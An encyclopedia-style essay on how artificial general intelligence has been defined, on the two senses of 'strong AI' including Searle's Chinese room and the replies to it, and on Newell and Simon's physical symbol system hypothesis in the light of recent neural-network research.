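# Artificial general intelligence: its definitions, the strong AI label, and human performance as the minimum bar

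## Where the term comes from and what a definition has to settle

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that can do most or all cognitive tasks at least as well as a person. In September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, said that AGI may have arrived or become imminent with its new model, GPT-6 Astra. Other researchers said that today's machines, including Astra, do not yet qualify (Musser, 2026, *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*).

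Part of this disagreement is about what the machines can do, but much of it is about what "AGI" means, so two people can agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a system is AGI. Musser notes that AGI came several years ago by some older definitions, while by others AI systems still lack essential faculties.

### Breadth, skill and superintelligence

AGI contrasts with narrow AI, a system competent at only one task or a small family of tasks. Pennachin and Goertzel give chess-playing, medical diagnosis, car driving, algebra and theorem-proving as examples in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the opening chapter of the 2007 book that put the term AGI into circulation. They observed that the field had programs good at chess and programs good at proving theorems in particular sorts of logic, but none good at logical and mathematical reasoning in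 general.

Generality is the breadth of tasks a system can do, and skill is how well it does them. A system can have a lot of one and little of the other. A pocket calculator multiplies long numbers faster and more reliably than any person, but does very little else. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, played better than almost anyone alive but could not hold a conversation about the game. A chatbot running on one of the first large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word) would attempt a poem, a recipe, a legal question or a few lines of code, but do most of these badly. The chatbot was the most general of the three machines and the least skilled at its own job.

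Chatbots then improved, but at first they did not match professionals. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, published a short survey of definitions called *AGI*. It describes a scale that Google DeepMind researchers proposed in 2023. On that scale, the ChatGPT and Gemini of the time counted as "Emerging AGI", meaning they had broad abilities but performed below the median skilled person in most domains.

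A language model trains on a single task, predicting the next word, so a crude count of tasks makes it as narrow as a chess engine. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser he thinks that count is misleading. Predicting text well takes grammar and considerable knowledge of the world, so users can ask the finished model to do an open-ended range of things. Whatever one thinks of his further claim that this already amounts to AGI, he is surely right that breadth depends on what a system can do after training, not on how many tasks it trained on.

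Superintelligence means a system that far exceeds the best humans across most or all cognitive tasks. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good, in a passage that Gizmodo quotes, imagined a machine able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Some writers now use AGI to mean the same thing. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article on future war from Marine Corps University, defines both terms as an intellect that greatly exceeds human abilities in all relevant domains. That is far too demanding for the usual meaning of AGI, which would include a machine that only matched an ordinary adult at everything.

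### The model and the system around it

A definition also has to settle whether the label applies to a model or a system. A model is the program that training produces. Most people use a system, which combines the model with standing instructions, tools such as web search, ways of acting on a computer, and sometimes the ability to call on other AI systems. The software that supplies memory, tools and the means of action is called a harness.

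In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) argue for testing the whole system rather than the model alone, because developers often do not disclose how their systems work and the parts may be hard to separate. Scores for the model alone would also be a poor guide to how the system performs in use.

This has a drawback, as Burnell and colleagues acknowledge. The intelligence attributed to a model then depends on the harness around it, which is a little like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. If a system can search the internet during a test of its memory for historical events, the test measures how well it searches rather than what it remembers. Burnell and colleagues' minimum remedy is to give the human participants the same tools. That makes the comparison fair, but the test still doesn't measure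 memory. When someone says that a named model is or is not AGI, it therefore helps to know which harness they mean.

### From "any work a man can do" to a new name

The ambition to build machines with general intelligence is much older than the term. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. Two years later Marvin Minsky, another founder, expected the problem of creating artificial intelligence to be substantially solved within a generation. By the early 1970s it was clear that they had badly underestimated the difficulty, and funding agencies began to press for useful applications instead. Interest revived in the 1980s with Japan's Fifth Generation project, whose ten-year goals included machines that could hold a casual conversation, and collapsed again when the project missed its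 goals. In the 1990s most researchers worked on specific problems where they could show results, such as speech recognition, and many avoided talk of human-level machines for fear of being seen as dreamers.

Pennachin and Goertzel questioned the assumption behind much narrow AI work that solving small problems in isolation adds up to solving the larger problem of general intelligence. They granted that such work helps, but held that the best way to build one aspect of a mind on its own is often very different from the best way to build it as part of a whole.

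The phrase "artificial general intelligence" first appeared, as far as anyone has found, outside AI research altogether. Gubrud (1997), in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, was writing about arms races. Mark Gubrud's worry was that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI would each let a state automate its military production, so that rivals of roughly equal strength would feel pressure to build up, and perhaps to strike, before the other side did. In that setting he needed to say what sort of AI would have this effect. His definition has three parts:

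- The systems "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed".
- They can "acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge".
- They are usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence.

The last part carries most of the weight. What matters, Gubrud wrote, is that such systems can replace human brains in tasks that run from managing a mine or a factory to piloting an aircraft or planning a battle. They need not copy the brain's design, and they need not be conscious or have any competence that is irrelevant to the job. He also doubted that they would stop at parity. A machine that merely reproduced human intelligence would work without tiring, have immediate access to databases and fast calculation, and be open to copying without a twenty-year education, so that matching people would probably already mean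 surpassing them. (Burnell and colleagues quote his definition without the words "industrial or military", which makes it look wider than it was.)

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, came up with the phrase independently a few years later. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher Legg had worked for, and Cassio Pennachin were editing a collection of papers on ambitious AI projects, with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel told Muehlhauser (2013), in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, that he feared the title would cause offence because narrow AI is real AI too. He emailed friends for suggestions and took Legg's without much enthusiasm. He also had reasons to avoid "strong AI", including that philosophers already used it for a claim about minds.

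Sources differ on the year. Burnell and colleagues, who include Legg, date the coinage to 2001. Goertzel (2011), in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, puts it at "2002 or so". It cannot be much later, since Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, describes his paper as a chapter of a forthcoming book called *Real AI: New Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, which combines the old title with the new phrase. The book came out at the end of November 2006 with a 2007 copyright date. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's article only some years after Legg's suggestion.

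Goertzel and Pennachin offer what they call a loose definition in the preface to *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007). By this definition, an AGI has "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and can learn to solve new problems that it did not know about when it was created.

Goertzel and Pennachin's definition almost describes a different thing from Gubrud's. It requires self-understanding, which Gubrud's did not, but it doesn't mention human performance or require that the machine be able to do anybody's job. They considered "Human-Level Intelligence" as a name for the field but rejected it, because people's competence varies so much between kinds of task that it is hard to say what the human level would be for a machine of quite different design. A system could satisfy their definition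 and still be worse than most people at most things. A fleet of machines that ran every mine, factory and air force but learned nothing after delivery might come close to satisfying Gubrud's.

The difference in purpose explains some of this. Gubrud wanted to know when human labour would stop limiting arms production. Goertzel wanted a shared term for researchers, and said that one aim was to make it easier to attract money and collaborators for his own projects. At the first AGI workshop, in Bethesda in 2006, he found that many AI researchers had been hiding their interest in the subject to protect their reputations. He kept later conferences neutral about method, and a definition that tied AGI to one kind of design would have undermined that neutrality.

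### Four choices

Gubrud and the two editors disagree because they made different decisions about which tasks count, which people the system is compared with, how well it must do, and what kind of evidence settles whether it qualifies. Anyone who defines AGI has to make these decisions, openly or by default. OpenAI's 2018 charter, for instance, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

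| Definition or test | Tasks | Comparison group | How well | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gubrud | Industrial and military operations | Whoever would otherwise do the work | Well enough to replace them | Usefulness on the job; consciousness irrelevant |
| Goertzel and Pennachin | A variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts | None | Unstated | Learning new problems; self-understanding |
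| OpenAI's charter | Most economically valuable work | "Humans" | Better than them | Performance at work |
| Burnell and colleagues | Ten cognitive faculties | Adults with at least an upper secondary education | A position in the human distribution | Behaviour on unseen tests |

A definition of AGI that refers to "all tasks" can't mean literally all of them. Goertzel concedes that "general" is a problematic word, since any real system will be better at some kinds of problem than others. The same is true of people. Pennachin and Goertzel point out that much of human intelligence serves situations our ancestors met often, such as social life, vision and movement. Most people estimate probabilities poorly in the abstract but much better when the same problem is presented as a familiar social situation. A list of tasks drawn from what humans do well therefore favours humans.

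Burnell and colleagues draw on psychology and neuroscience to identify ten faculties: perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking), executive functions such as planning, problem solving, and social cognition. Gubrud started from jobs rather than faculties. A system might score well on all ten faculties and still fail at a job such as running a mine, and Burnell and colleagues say that the link between faculties and real-world performance needs more empirical work.

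A definition that refers to "human level" has to settle which humans it means, because a randomly chosen adult and a practising lawyer would perform very differently on a question of contract law. METR's survey opens with the common definition, a system that matches or exceeds human-level capabilities across the vast majority of cognitive tasks. It then adopts a much stricter one for its own use, under which AI must do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert would, including complicated projects that take months. Burnell and colleagues chose a demographically representative sample of adults as their comparison group, with an education requirement because real situations call on knowledge that people usually acquire through schooling.

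Once a definition fixes the comparison group, it must also settle how high in that group the system has to score, and on how many tasks. Burnell and colleagues describe three possible systems: one that falls below the human median on at least one of ten faculties, one that beats the median on all ten, and one that reaches the 99th percentile on all ten. They say that a system that lags behind people on even one faculty has not matched the generality of human intelligence, which would rule out a system that excels at the other nine. A definition with "most" in it, like OpenAI's, could still be met by such a system.

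A definition has to settle what counts as evidence of general intelligence. Burnell and colleagues consider only what a system can accomplish, not how it does it. Others also consider how the system learns. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to read the entire internet, and that after reading far less it would learn and reason better than people do. By that standard, two systems with identical scores could be judged differently. Goertzel and Pennachin's definition includes self-understanding, which is harder to classify because an examiner might look for it in behaviour or might insist on knowing something about the system's inner workings.

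Other tests use economic effects as evidence. METR lists two, $100 billion in profits and 10% annual growth in world GDP. Accountants and statisticians can check the results, but profit also depends on prices, competitors and the law, and growth depends on how fast firms adopt new technology. A capable machine could fail both tests for years because hospitals and ministries were slow to buy it, and a very profitable narrow system could pass the first.

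## Strong AI: a thesis about minds and a label for capable machines

Many people use "strong AI" as another name for AGI. The phrase originally named a philosophical thesis about minds, which is one reason Goertzel did not want it for his field. Both uses are still current, so a claim about "strong AI" can be true in one sense and false in the other.

### A claim about what a program is enough for

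The older use of "strong AI" comes from the philosopher John Searle, whose *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) distinguished two views of what computer models of thought achieve. Weak AI, which Searle did not object to, is the view that the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind because it lets researchers state and test their hypotheses more rigorously. Strong AI is the view that a suitably programmed computer "really is a mind". On this view, the computer literally understands things, and its program also explains how people understand them.

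Searle's terms "strong AI" and "weak AI" name two views that people can hold about the same machine. His main example was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, people say no, although the story never mentions it. Schank's program could give the same answer because it had a representation of what normally happens in restaurants. A believer in weak AI would call the program a useful model of how people fill such gaps. A believer in strong AI would add that the program understood the story.

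Ten years later, in the *Scientific American* article *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, Searle (1990) made the thesis more precise. Strong AI holds that a computer running the right program must be thinking, not just that it might be, because running the right program is all there is to thinking. The material makes no difference, so the thesis covers a computer built from old beer cans and powered by windmills. One case of running the right program without understanding would be enough to refute the thesis.

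### The Chinese room

Searle offered himself as that case. He imagines being alone in a locked room. He knows no Chinese and could not confidently tell Chinese writing from Japanese. People outside give him a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with rules in English for matching it to the first. A third batch comes with more rules, which tell him what symbols to hand back in response to the symbols in that batch. The rules identify every symbol by its shape alone.

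Unknown to Searle, the people outside call the first batch of symbols a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the English rules the program, and the symbols he hands back answers. Eventually he becomes so good at following the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that his answers match a native Chinese speaker's.

The same people also give Searle stories and questions in English, which he answers well because he speaks the language. Retellings often leave this part out, but the argument needs the contrast. His English and Chinese answers look equally good to an outsider, yet he knows that the English story is about a hamburger and has no idea what the Chinese one is about.

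When Searle handles the Chinese text, he does everything a computer does when it runs the program. If running the program were enough for understanding, he would understand Chinese, and he doesn't. He concludes that no computer understands Chinese just by running the program. He agrees with critics that understanding comes in degrees, since he understands English fully, French less well and German even less, but he says the computer's understanding is zero.

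### The argument in premises

Searle later restated the argument without the room. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* gives the 1984 version, which is close to the one in *Scientific American*:

- Programs are purely formal. They consist of rules for handling symbols by their form (syntax).
- Human minds have contents. Thoughts are about things (semantics).
- Syntax by itself does not constitute semantic content and is not enough to produce it.
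- Therefore programs by themselves do not constitute minds and are not enough to produce them.

Searle used the room to support the premise that syntax is not enough for meaning, and he also gave a separate reason for it. Suppose he treats the symbols in the room as chess moves, while someone at the window reads them as stock-market predictions. The symbols alone do not determine whether they are about hamburgers, chess or shares, so any meaning they have must come from somewhere else.

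The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland replied with an analogy. Someone waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light cannot consist of electromagnetic waves. The conclusion is false, and the person sees no light because the magnet moves far too slowly to produce visible light. The Chinese room might be an equally poor test for understanding. Searle answered that electromagnetic waves have causal powers for physicists to discover, whereas a 0 or a 1, taken purely as a symbol, can do nothing except trigger the next step of the program.

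That is a good answer for symbols in the abstract, but a running computer is a physical object in which some states cause others. The philosopher David Chalmers made this point with a parody, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not enough to make a cake. Searle held that anything the physical machine adds comes from its hardware, which believers in strong AI regard as irrelevant. They can reply that a program organises the causes inside the hardware, and that this organisation, which many materials could share, produces a mind. Searle's premises do not rule this out, which is probably the weakest point in his argument.

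### Four replies

Searle had heard most of the standard objections before he published, because he had presented the argument to AI researchers.

The systems reply grants that the man does not understand Chinese, but holds that the whole system does, including the man, the rule book, the notes and the stores of symbols. Its proponents reject the step from "the man doesn't understand" to "nothing here understands". Without that step, the room does not support the premise that syntax is not enough. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and symbols, do all the calculations in his head and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not understand a word of Chinese. He added that if taking in one thing and giving out another according to a program were enough for understanding, his stomach would understand too.

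Some critics respond that a running program might create a mind distinct from that of the man who runs it. If the people outside ask in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the answers will not describe Searle. One program might even answer Chinese and Korean questions with two incompatible sets of memories. Searle's ignorance of Chinese would then leave open whether another mind in the room understands it. Searle thought that this begged the question, since the only reason to believe in the second mind is that the answers are good. He has a point, but a stalemate weakens his position more than theirs, because he claimed to have a decisive refutation.

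Supporters of the **robot reply** would put the computer in a robot with a camera and arms, and let it see, walk and hammer nails. Its word for hamburger could then get its meaning from contact with hamburgers. They accept that symbol handling alone gives no meaning, but argue that a computer with the right connections to the world has more than a program and so could understand. Searle pointed out that this gives up strong AI, and he also denied that the robot would understand. He imagined himself inside it, doing the computer's work. Some of the symbols he receives come from the camera and some that he hands back move the arms, but he doesn't know this and has only more symbols to sort. The philosopher Jerry Fodor replied that a man sitting in the robot's head may be the wrong kind of connection, and that its failure wouldn't show that every connection would fail.

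In the **brain-simulator reply**, the program simulates every nerve firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker who is reading the story. Critics use this case to challenge the premise that syntax is not enough, at least for this program. If the formal pattern is the same in both, they argue, it is hard to see why the speaker understands and the machine does not. Searle replaced the computer with water pipes and had the man open and close valves, with one connection for every synapse. He said that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese because, just as a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet, a simulation copies the pattern of the firings without their power to cause mental states.

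As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, this version relies on the intuition that waterworks can't understand, rather than on Searle's report that he himself doesn't. That intuition is harder to apply if surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with devices that do the same job. The person's behaviour would never change, yet anyone who agrees with Searle has to accept that at some stage the person might stop meaning anything by their words.

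The Churchlands thought Searle was right about programs like Schank's but wrong about neural networks, in which many simple units work in parallel. Searle answered by replacing the room with a gym full of English speakers, each doing the work of a few units. Any parallel computation can also run one step at a time, so he saw no difference in principle between the two. If he was right, his argument applies to today's language models as much as to Schank's program.

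The **other-minds reply** holds that we know other people understand things only from how they behave, so we should draw the same conclusion about a machine that behaves the same way. Its supporters therefore reject Searle's description of the room as a place where good answers come without understanding. Searle replied briefly that the issue was what we attribute to other people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do.

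If two creatures behave identically and only one of them understands, no observer can tell which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy extends this worry to language models. If they came to use language as well as people do in every context, "real" understanding would be undetectable and would add nothing to the purposes for which we use language. This doesn't prove Searle wrong, but it is a good reason to leave understanding in his sense out of any definition of AGI meant to be testable.

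### How the label moved

Another group of critics told Searle that engineers would one day build devices with whatever causal powers a mind needs, and that these would be artificial intelligence too. Searle's only objection was that this trivialised strong AI by redefining it as whatever artificially produces and explains cognition. His own abstract had made the confusion easier by glossing "strong AI" as any attempt "literally to create intentionality artificially" (intentionality is the property of being about something), which describes a project rather than a thesis about programs.

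Later writers, of whom the inventor Ray Kurzweil is the best known, went further than those critics and dropped the mind from the definition as well. The Kurzweil Library's *Long Live AI* (2005), a summary of a piece he wrote for *Forbes*, defines strong AI as "machine intelligence with the full range of human intelligence". Kurzweil thought the hardware would be ready by about 2020, based on an estimate that matching all the regions of the brain takes some 10 quadrillion calculations a second. That estimate covers what the brain does, with no separate allowance for consciousness. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) discusses strong AI under robotics and the Chinese room some two hundred pages later, among the replies to critics.

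The opposite of the term changed too. For Searle, it was weak AI, a modest view of what computer models are good for. For Kurzweil, it was narrow AI. Mike Treder of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies quotes him defining this as machine intelligence that equals or exceeds human intelligence "for specific tasks". Kurzweil's examples included programs that route e-mail, diagnose heart disease and land aircraft. Often the easiest way to tell which sense of "strong AI" a writer means is to see what they contrast it with, but this can fail because some people now say "weak AI" when they mean narrow AI.

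Kurzweil had a reason to use one label for both senses of "strong AI". He held that a system that appeared able to understand Chinese would have to understand it. On that view, a machine with the full range of human abilities also has a mind. For someone who agrees with Searle, using one label assumes the answer to his question of whether a machine that appears to understand actually does.

Reference works record both senses of "strong AI". Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* describes Searle's distinction, and its fourth edition adds that the term later came to mean human-level or general AI.

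### Full AI, human-level AI and AI-complete

Unlike "strong AI", "full AI" has no separate meaning in philosophy. Its best-known use is by the physicist Stephen Hawking, who told the BBC in December 2014 that "the development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race". He feared that such a machine would redesign itself faster and faster while people, limited by slow biological evolution, fell behind. This fear depends on what the machine can do, not on whether it has experiences.

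The term "human-level AI" includes its standard of comparison. John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name in the 1950s, used the phrase in the title of a 1996 paper, *From Here to Human-Level AI*. He readily ascribed minds to machines, and Searle quotes him as writing that even thermostats can be said to have beliefs. For McCarthy, reaching human level was therefore much harder than having mental states.

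"AI-complete" describes problems rather than machines. People usually credit the term to Fanya Montalvo, a computer scientist who modelled it in the 1980s on "NP-complete" from the theory of computation. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a computer can efficiently translate every other problem in NP into it, so a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for all of them. By analogy, fully solving an AI-complete problem would require solving the whole problem of general intelligence. Understanding ordinary language is a standard example.

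The analogy with NP-completeness is loose. Mathematicians prove that a problem is NP-complete by reducing a known NP-complete problem to it, whereas calling a problem AI-complete is a guess about how much solving it depends on other abilities. Translation between languages was another common example of an AI-complete problem. Language models now translate well but remain worse than people at some other things, so either translation was never AI-complete or the hardest translations still need abilities that the models lack.

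### Three machines

An imaginary machine that does all human work but has no mind shows how the two senses of strong AI differ. It is strong AI in the capability sense, and it would also be AGI under OpenAI's charter or Gubrud's definition. But it doesn't support strong AI in Searle's sense, and it would be a counterexample to that thesis if its program were one that believers in the thesis had accepted as sufficient for a mind. Searle expected machines of roughly this kind to be possible, and gave his desk adding machine as a simple example of capacity without understanding.

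A conscious machine with few skills, such as a robot with the awareness, desires and beliefs of a dog and no language, would fall far short of strong AI in the capability sense. But if its program alone made it conscious, so that any computer running that program would be conscious too, Searle's version of strong AI would be true. His thesis could therefore be true even if no one ever built AGI.

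The remaining case is a machine whose mind comes from its physical make-up, not its program. Searle wrote that an artificial nervous system sufficiently like ours could obviously think, and that other chemistries might work as well. He also saw no logical reason why a computer, which gives off heat and a humming noise, could not give off consciousness too, although he thought the idea scientifically out of the question. Such a machine would not make strong AI true, because its program would not be the source of its mind. In the capability sense, it would count as strong AI only if it were capable enough, whether or not it had a mind.

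### Whether AGI needs a mind

Searle's argument doesn't show that AGI in the usual sense is impossible, since he starts by assuming a program that answers questions as well as a native speaker does. It also gives no reason to expect that anyone will build AGI. The room itself would be a poor candidate for AGI because it only answers questions, and does so very slowly. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought the slowness mattered, because a creature that cannot work out what is happening in time to respond is not intelligent in practice.

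Searle's argument would matter to a definition of AGI that required real understanding or consciousness. Under such a definition, a computer could do everything a person does and still not qualify as AGI, unless something besides its program gave it a mind. Some philosophers think understanding requires consciousness. In 1980 Searle wrote mainly about understanding and intentionality, but by 2010 he was stating his conclusion in terms of consciousness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the original argument does not directly support this shift. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad holds that even a robot whose symbols connect to the world would lack the feeling of understanding.

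These are claims about understanding, which most people who define AGI have not addressed. Gubrud leaves out consciousness, as do Burnell and colleagues. A 2026 comment in *Nature* also relies on performance when it argues that existing systems already qualify. Goertzel and Pennachin come closest to an exception by including self-understanding, but a machine might have that by keeping an accurate model of its own abilities, with or without conscious experience. The Google DeepMind researchers who proposed the 2023 scale of AGI levels considered Searle's strong AI and decided against using it because scientists do not agree on any way to determine whether a machine is conscious.

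## General intelligent action: what it requires and whether it needs a body

Searle denied that handling symbols by rules could give a machine a mind. Four years before he published that argument, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, had claimed in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976) that handling symbols is what makes intelligent behaviour possible. They called this behaviour "general intelligent action", a phrase some writers now use as another name for AGI.

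### Physical symbol systems

Newell and Simon define a symbol as a physical pattern, such as a string of bits in a computer's memory. Symbols combine into larger structures called expressions, and the system has processes that create, change, copy and destroy expressions. An expression designates an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on the object. The system interprets an expression by carrying out the process that the expression designates.

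A chess program with a robot arm might store an expression for the white knight on a certain square. The expression designates the knight because the program chooses moves according to where the piece stands and can have the arm pick it up. Another expression designates the procedure for listing legal moves, and the program interprets that expression by running the procedure.

Newell and Simon also require that a symbol can designate any expression, that expressions last until some process changes them, and that the system can hold a practically unlimited number of them. General-purpose computers come close to meeting these conditions. "Symbol" is a technical term here, and in *Physical symbol systems* (1980) Newell called it a further hypothesis that the term covers the symbols people use every day.

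Newell and Simon's physical symbol system hypothesis is that a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". By "sufficient" they mean that any large enough physical symbol system can be organised to be generally intelligent. By "necessary" they mean that anything generally intelligent will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system.

Newell and Simon offered the physical symbol system hypothesis as an empirical law and compared it to the cell doctrine in biology and the germ theory of disease. The germ theory is an awkward comparison because it only describes a kind of cause for doctors to look for, so it survived the discovery that many diseases have other causes. The hypothesis claims that being a symbol system is necessary for general intelligence, so a single generally intelligent thing that was not a symbol system would refute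 it.

### What counts as general intelligent action

Newell and Simon explain "general intelligent action" in one sentence, which begins by setting its scope as "the same scope of intelligence as we see in human action". This describes a range, but doesn't set a required score or specify which people to compare against. It also leaves open whether the range is that of one person or of everyone together, which matters because no individual can do everything that people do.

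Newell and Simon require that intelligent behaviour be possible "in any real situation". They seem to be contrasting this with tasks so limited that a programmer can foresee every variation. Nobody could meet the requirement literally, since a surgeon at the controls of a failing aircraft will probably crash it, but people cope at least passably with many situations that nobody prepared them for.

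The behaviour must also suit the system's own ends, so anyone judging it has to know what the system is trying to do. An adult who deliberately loses a chess game to a child is behaving intelligently. Newell and Simon don't require the ends to be human or chosen by the system, so a machine that only pursued its users' goals could qualify.

The behaviour must also adapt to the demands of the environment. A delivery robot that takes the same route every day serves its purpose well until roadworks block the route.

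Newell and Simon's definition applies only "within some limits of speed and complexity". People have limits too, and Newell and Simon thought that a system with limited resources shows its intelligence by choosing well what to try next. But they don't specify the limits, which leaves room to excuse almost any failure. The clause can also count against a machine that is too slow, as Dennett's point about the Chinese room suggests.

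General intelligent action is a standard of behaviour that a system either meets or doesn't. The hypothesis about symbols is a separate claim about the mechanism that can meet it, so someone can accept the standard and reject the hypothesis. Most later definitions of AGI keep a similar standard and leave out symbols.

### Whether symbols are enough

Newell and Simon's evidence for sufficiency was twenty years of programs that solved puzzles and scheduling problems, interpreted visual scenes, handled some natural language and played chess well enough to compete with serious amateurs. They saw no sign of a limit and blamed slow progress mainly on modest funding and the labour of building each system. Many narrow programs are weak evidence that a general one is possible. Newell and Simon partly answered this objection by describing the General Problem Solver, a program that separated problem-solving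 methods from knowledge about any particular task.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought this approach would fail in "any real situation". A chess program works inside a frame, meaning its designer has already decided which facts can matter. The weather never matters in chess, but almost anything can become relevant in ordinary life. Physics World's *Why artificial intelligence has brought scientists and philosophers together* reports his view that there is no "frame of all frames", and that more knowledge or computing capacity will not supply one. He thought people deal with the world through familiar skills and practices, and theorise only when those fail.

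Dreyfus did not think AI was impossible, but he argued in *Mind Over Machine* (1986) that a device with human-like intelligence would need a body more or less like ours and an upbringing in a society more or less like ours.

Dreyfus's objection was strong against programs that stored facts and rules. Language models are a harder case for him, because nobody wrote frames for them, yet Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) observe in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that they handle a great variety of tasks without extreme sensitivity to wording. They still make mistakes about what is relevant. The same paper reports that capital letters, misspellings or a change of tone can lead a model to respond unsafely to a dangerous request. Dreyfus was probably wrong that more data and computing would do little to solve the problem of relevance, but the progress came from learning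 from examples, and he had been criticizing hand-written rules.

Stevan Harnad raised a different objection in 1990, the symbol grounding problem. He illustrated it with someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every definition leads to more symbols the learner can't read. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, describes the problem as whether a model's internal tokens connect to anything beyond other tokens.

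Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher at Stanford, answered several such critics in a 2007 review, which Rosenbloom (2023) summarises in *Rethinking the Physical Symbol Systems Hypothesis*. Nilsson said the complaint about grounding rests on a misunderstanding, because the hypothesis already includes grounding. His reply is reasonable, since designation requires that the system can affect the object or respond to it. But it gives up the idea that a computer manipulating symbols with no link to the world would be enough. A language model's behaviour depends on cats indirectly, through millions of sentences by people who have seen cats, and Newell and Simon's definition doesn't settle whether such a link counts.

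The sufficiency claim also depends on what counts as a symbol. If the bare 0s and 1s in a computer count, then a computer running a neural network is a symbol system too, and the claim is only that intelligence can run on a digital computer. The encyclopedia article *Physical symbol system* quotes the researchers David Touretzky and Dean Pomerleau, who wrote that sufficiency is then "a given" unless one is a dualist or a mystic.

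Rosenbloom thinks this defense gives up too much, because it relies on the fact that a symbol system can in principle carry out any computation. Newell and Simon had pointed to actual successes, and methods that calculate with quantities now do better on many of the same problems. The defense also ignores speed. If a mind has to do statistical and symbolic processing at the same pace, a machine that does the statistical part through symbolic steps could be too slow. This objection is fair, since Newell and Simon included a clause about speed themselves.

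### Whether symbols are necessary

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart described two rival views of the computer. Some researchers saw it as a system for manipulating mental symbols and relied on problem solving and logic, while others saw it as a medium for modelling the brain and relied on learning and statistics. Newell and Simon based their claim that general intelligent action requires a physical symbol system partly on the lack of any serious competitor. Newell thought symbolic programs were far ahead of the neural networks of his day.

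*Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, made an early challenge by defending robots that had no central symbolic model of their surroundings. Layers of simple behaviours, such as avoiding obstacles and wandering, linked their sensors fairly directly to their motors. Critics also stressed how much intelligent-looking behaviour is mindless, and Nilsson replied that mindless constructs yield only mindless behaviour. That reply is too quick as a dismissal of Brooks, whose robots adapted to real rooms when many symbolic programs could not. But the robots had nothing near the human range of abilities, so they could not refute a claim about general intelligent action.

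Neural language models are a more serious threat to the claim. In 1988, the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that anyone who understands "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs", and that traditional neural networks did not guarantee this ability. Griffiths and colleagues argue that modern networks now do about as well as people on the same tests. For instance, about 67% of the sentences generated by GPT-2, an early language model, had a grammatical structure not found in its training data. If they are right, such behaviour alone does not show that a mind uses symbols.

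This doesn't refute necessity by itself, because Newell and Simon said that an intelligent system would prove, when analyzed, to be a symbol system. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) looks inside the model Llama3-70B to see how it picks up abstract rules. The model's early layers convert words into abstract variables, its middle layers work out the pattern among the variables, and its late layers turn the predicted variable back into a word.

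Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch to see where such mechanisms come from. A network saw an example such as "dog cat cat" (the pattern ABB) or "dog cat dog" (ABA), then the first two words of a new example, and had to supply the third. They then altered the network's internal activity at the first example's last word, subtracting the average activity for one pattern and adding the average for the other. If the network switched to the other pattern's answer, it was using an abstract representation of the rule.

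The networks almost never switched after training on 200 examples, but always did after 100,000 or more. With a vocabulary of 100 words, the switching rate was 5% with two rules and 95% with ten. Changing the architecture made little difference. Even plain multilayer networks, which lack the attention mechanism of a language model, developed the same signs. The networks apparently learned something like symbols when the data were too varied for shortcuts to work.

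McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested a general account of how a network could store structure as a list of numbers. In "cats chase dogs", each word fills a role, such as subject or object. Their formula for the whole sentence is

E = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

where fᵢ is the list of numbers for a word, rᵢ is the list for its role, ⊗ multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other, and W and b apply the same adjustment to every sentence. McCoy and colleagues found that this formula closely approximated the internal representations of seven language models.

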